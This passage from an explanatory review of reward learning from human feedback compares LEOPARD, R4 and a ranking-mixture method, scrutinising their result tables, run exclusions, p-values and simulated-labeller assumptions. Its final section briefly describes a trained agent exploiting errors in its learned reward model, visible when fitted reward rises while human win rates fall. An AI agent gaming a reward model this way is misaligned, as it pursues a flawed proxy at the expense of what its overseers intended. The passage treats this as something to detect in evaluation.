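| Ant | 2,630 ± 322 | 150 ± 131 | −766 ± 216 | 1,780 ± 399 (DeepIRL) |

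With both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD beat both baselines on every task, by at least 2.8 standard errors of the difference. But mixed feedback put the baselines at a disadvantage. When demonstrations took up the whole budget, DeepIRL did better than it had with mixed feedback on every task, and AILP did better on all but Half Cheetah, where it scored close to zero either way. A developer who already had DeepIRL or AILP would therefore have used only demonstrations, which on Cliff Walking and Lunar Lander would have matched or slightly beaten LEOPARD's mixed-feedback score.

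LEOPARD also improved on Lunar Lander when it had only demonstrations, scoring −34 ± 26. In that condition it beat the baselines on three tasks and scored lower than DeepIRL only on Cliff Walking (580 ± 199 against 849 ± 102). That difference is about 1.2 standard errors, so the two methods may be equally good there.

Some features of the design favoured LEOPARD. Brown and colleagues set the amount of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed for moderate performance, which may be too little for the other methods. They left out AILP's initial exploration and its method for choosing which pairs to ask about, on the grounds that LEOPARD could use both too. LEOPARD also received the ranking of the demonstrations, which the baselines can't use. The results therefore support LEOPARD as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the RRPO likelihood rather than the extra rankings,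 the smoothness penalty or the stopping rule.

### The runs that Brown and colleagues removed

The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs that scored below −3,000 in any round after the first. An agent has to fall about 28 times in a 250-step episode to score that badly. Brown and colleagues removed three of LEOPARD's 16 runs with demonstrations alone, and none of DeepIRL's. If those three runs had finished at −3,000, LEOPARD's mean would have been −91 instead of 580. The excluded runs may have recovered by the end, since one bad round was enough to exclude them.

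In the main comparison, the exclusions mostly helped the baseline pipeline. Brown and colleagues removed two LEOPARD runs and seven of the 16 runs behind the pipeline's score of 1.

An average can reasonably leave out extreme values, because one terrible run in sixteen can swamp the rest. But the reward model should prevent an agent from repeatedly walking off a cliff, so the share of runs that fail this way should be reported separately. A developer choosing between two methods should look at both the average and the failure rate.

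### Which feedback helped

Brown and colleagues then trained LEOPARD on five mixtures of feedback:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Preferences and positive demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
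| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

In Cliff Walking, agents trained using preferences alone scored −252 on average, with a standard error of 2. In this version of the task, an agent loses 1 point per ordinary step and gains 5 for each step at the goal. An agent that never falls and never reaches the goal scores −250, while the best possible score is about 1,175. The average therefore suggests that nearly every agent learned to avoid the cliff and then stayed away from the goal, even though the simulated labeller gave extra credit for being near it. A demonstration can show what the goal is worth, but preferences between clips of the agent's own behaviour can't if the agent never gets there.

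Brown and colleagues conclude that combining feedback types is often beneficial, but the evidence for this is thin. Combining preferences with positive demonstrations beat the better of the two used alone on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but by less than one standard error on both, and did worse on the other two tasks. At the spread seen on Half Cheetah, a difference of 630 points would need about 74 runs per condition to amount to two standard errors.

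Negative demonstrations had larger effects. Replacing some of the positive demonstrations with negative ones went with a drop from 5,020 to 2,870 on Half Cheetah and from 3,000 to 754 on Ant. On Cliff Walking the score rose from 580 to 883, and Brown and colleagues didn't have to remove any runs. However, adding negative demonstrations to preferences and positive demonstrations lowered the Cliff Walking score from 670 to 514. (The paper's text says that the full mixture did best on Cliff Walking, but its own table gives first place to positive and negative demonstrations.)

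These numbers don't show that negative demonstrations are harmful on Half Cheetah and Ant. All the mixtures shared one total budget, so runs with negative demonstrations had fewer positive ones, which could also explain their lower scores. The encoding is another possible cause, because RRPO's least accurate factors come from ranking negative demonstrations below agent trajectories, which Brown and colleagues did on those two tasks but not on Cliff Walking. Adding negative demonstrations to a fixed number of positive ones, under both encodings, would separate these explanations.

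### What the simulated labeller left untested

The simulated labeller followed the same formula as the fitted model, so the likelihood for pairs was correct by construction. The labeller also made very few mistakes. An agent that scores 5,650 on Half Cheetah earns about 181 points in a 32-step fragment. A slightly slower agent that earns 10% less falls 18 points behind. At β = 1, the labeller would prefer the slower fragment about once in 70 million comparisons. In Cliff Walking, a single extra fall lowers the reward by 99 points, which makes a mistake even less likely. The labeller had a real chance of choosing the worse fragment only when the rewards were nearly equal.

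Brown and colleagues didn't vary β on its own, so their experiments can't show how LEOPARD would perform with a careless labeller or a badly chosen coefficient. They also didn't vary how sparse the rankings were. The demonstrations came with complete, error-free rankings within the positive and negative groups, although the method accepts partial ones. A useful follow-up would keep the demonstrations fixed and remove a growing share of their rankings, then repeat this with labellers who make mistakes.

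### Scores from human ratings

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with people. Seven participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged hopping robot, with some doing both. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12. The researchers fitted reward models to 100 ratings per person and trained a new agent on each model.

R4's agents scored −27.7 on average with the arm and 1,410 with the hopper. Using the same ratings, an earlier rating-based method, RbRL, scored −44.6 and 724. R4 did almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. But the instructions told participants which behaviours were better, for example that several hops were better than one, so the study mainly tested whether people could apply a known standard consistently.

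R4 also did better than RbRL when the ratings contained artificial errors. Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the ratings to a neighbouring class in a double-pendulum balancing task, and R4 with 80% of the ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10% altered. They explain that, under noise, R4's loss is lowest when a trajectory's predicted rank equals its average rating, so the order is preserved as long as better trajectories still get higher ratings on average.

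In six further tasks with simulated feedback, R4's agents had higher mean final scores than agents trained with three preference-based methods. On Humanoid-stand, R4 scored 537 and the best of the three scored 30. Each method received the same number of judgements, but a person has to watch two clips to give a preference and only one to give a rating.

The p-values overstate some of these differences. Each method had five runs, but the p-values for final scores match tests that treat 50 observations per method as independent. On Walker-walk, for example, R4 scored 737 (standard deviation 173) and the closest competitor scored 627 (standard deviation 199), with a reported p-value of 0.005. With five runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Kharyal and colleagues also claim that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method on three tasks. In their table of areas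 under the learning curves, R4 meets their significance threshold against all four other methods only on Humanoid-stand.

### When labellers want different things

Using a single average score means assuming that there is one standard of good behaviour. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so adding the banana may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some room but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. People may reasonably disagree about where the banana should go.

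Suppose half of the people rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. A single Plackett–Luce model fits these rankings best when the middle shelf's reward is 0.35 higher than that of the other two. A robot that maximises this reward will use the middle shelf, which was nobody's first choice, and may knock the fruit down. The poor fit is a sign of the problem, since the model gives each of the two observed rankings a probability of only 0.17, barely above the one in six it would have if all six possible rankings were equally likely. A model with two reward functions could bring each probability close to 0.5.

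Myers and colleagues fit such a mixture. Each ranking comes from one of M reward functions, with unknown shares α₁ to α_M, so its probability is

P(ranking) = sum, over m from 1 to M, of α_m · (Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking under reward function m)

The model draws a reward function separately for each ranking, not once per labeller. This allows for people who change their priorities, such as a usually cautious driver who is in a hurry. But it doesn't use the fact that two rankings came from the same person, which is useful evidence when people are consistent.

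Short rankings can't always separate the reward functions in a mixture. Building on work by Zhao and colleagues, Myers and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of rankings of K items identifies a mixture of M reward functions if M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!. The result excludes exceptional cases, and it identifies each reward function only up to an added constant. Rankings of six items are therefore enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight for six. The condition is sufficient, so shorter rankings may also work in some cases.

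Since long rankings are hard to collect, Myers and colleagues choose each set of items to give the most expected information about the rewards and shares. They tested the method on a version of Lunar Lander with several tasks and on a real robot arm, with rankings from several users. They report that it learned the different reward functions from less data than the methods they adapted for comparison.

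A developer who fits a mixture of reward functions has to score the agent separately under each one, because an average would hide the users whom the agent serves badly.

### Measuring behaviour without the true reward

Outside a simulation, nobody has the true reward to score the agent with. The most direct substitute is to show people full trajectories from the trained agent and from a demonstrator or an earlier agent, and ask which they prefer. With 100 independent comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. These comparisons should stay out of the training data, at least until the evaluation is finished. If the fitted reward keeps rising during training while the win rate stays flat or falls, the agent is probably exploiting errors in the reward model.

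It also matters which agent the developer tests. LEOPARD's agents learned alongside the reward model for eight rounds, and new feedback in each round could correct the previous round's mistakes, so their scores measure the whole process. In the tests with fixed datasets, including the human study, Kharyal and colleagues finished the reward model before training a new agent on it. This is a harder test, because the new agent may find high-reward behaviour that no earlier agent tried. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward model should train agents on it with several random seeds, and have people look at the worst agent as well as a typical one.
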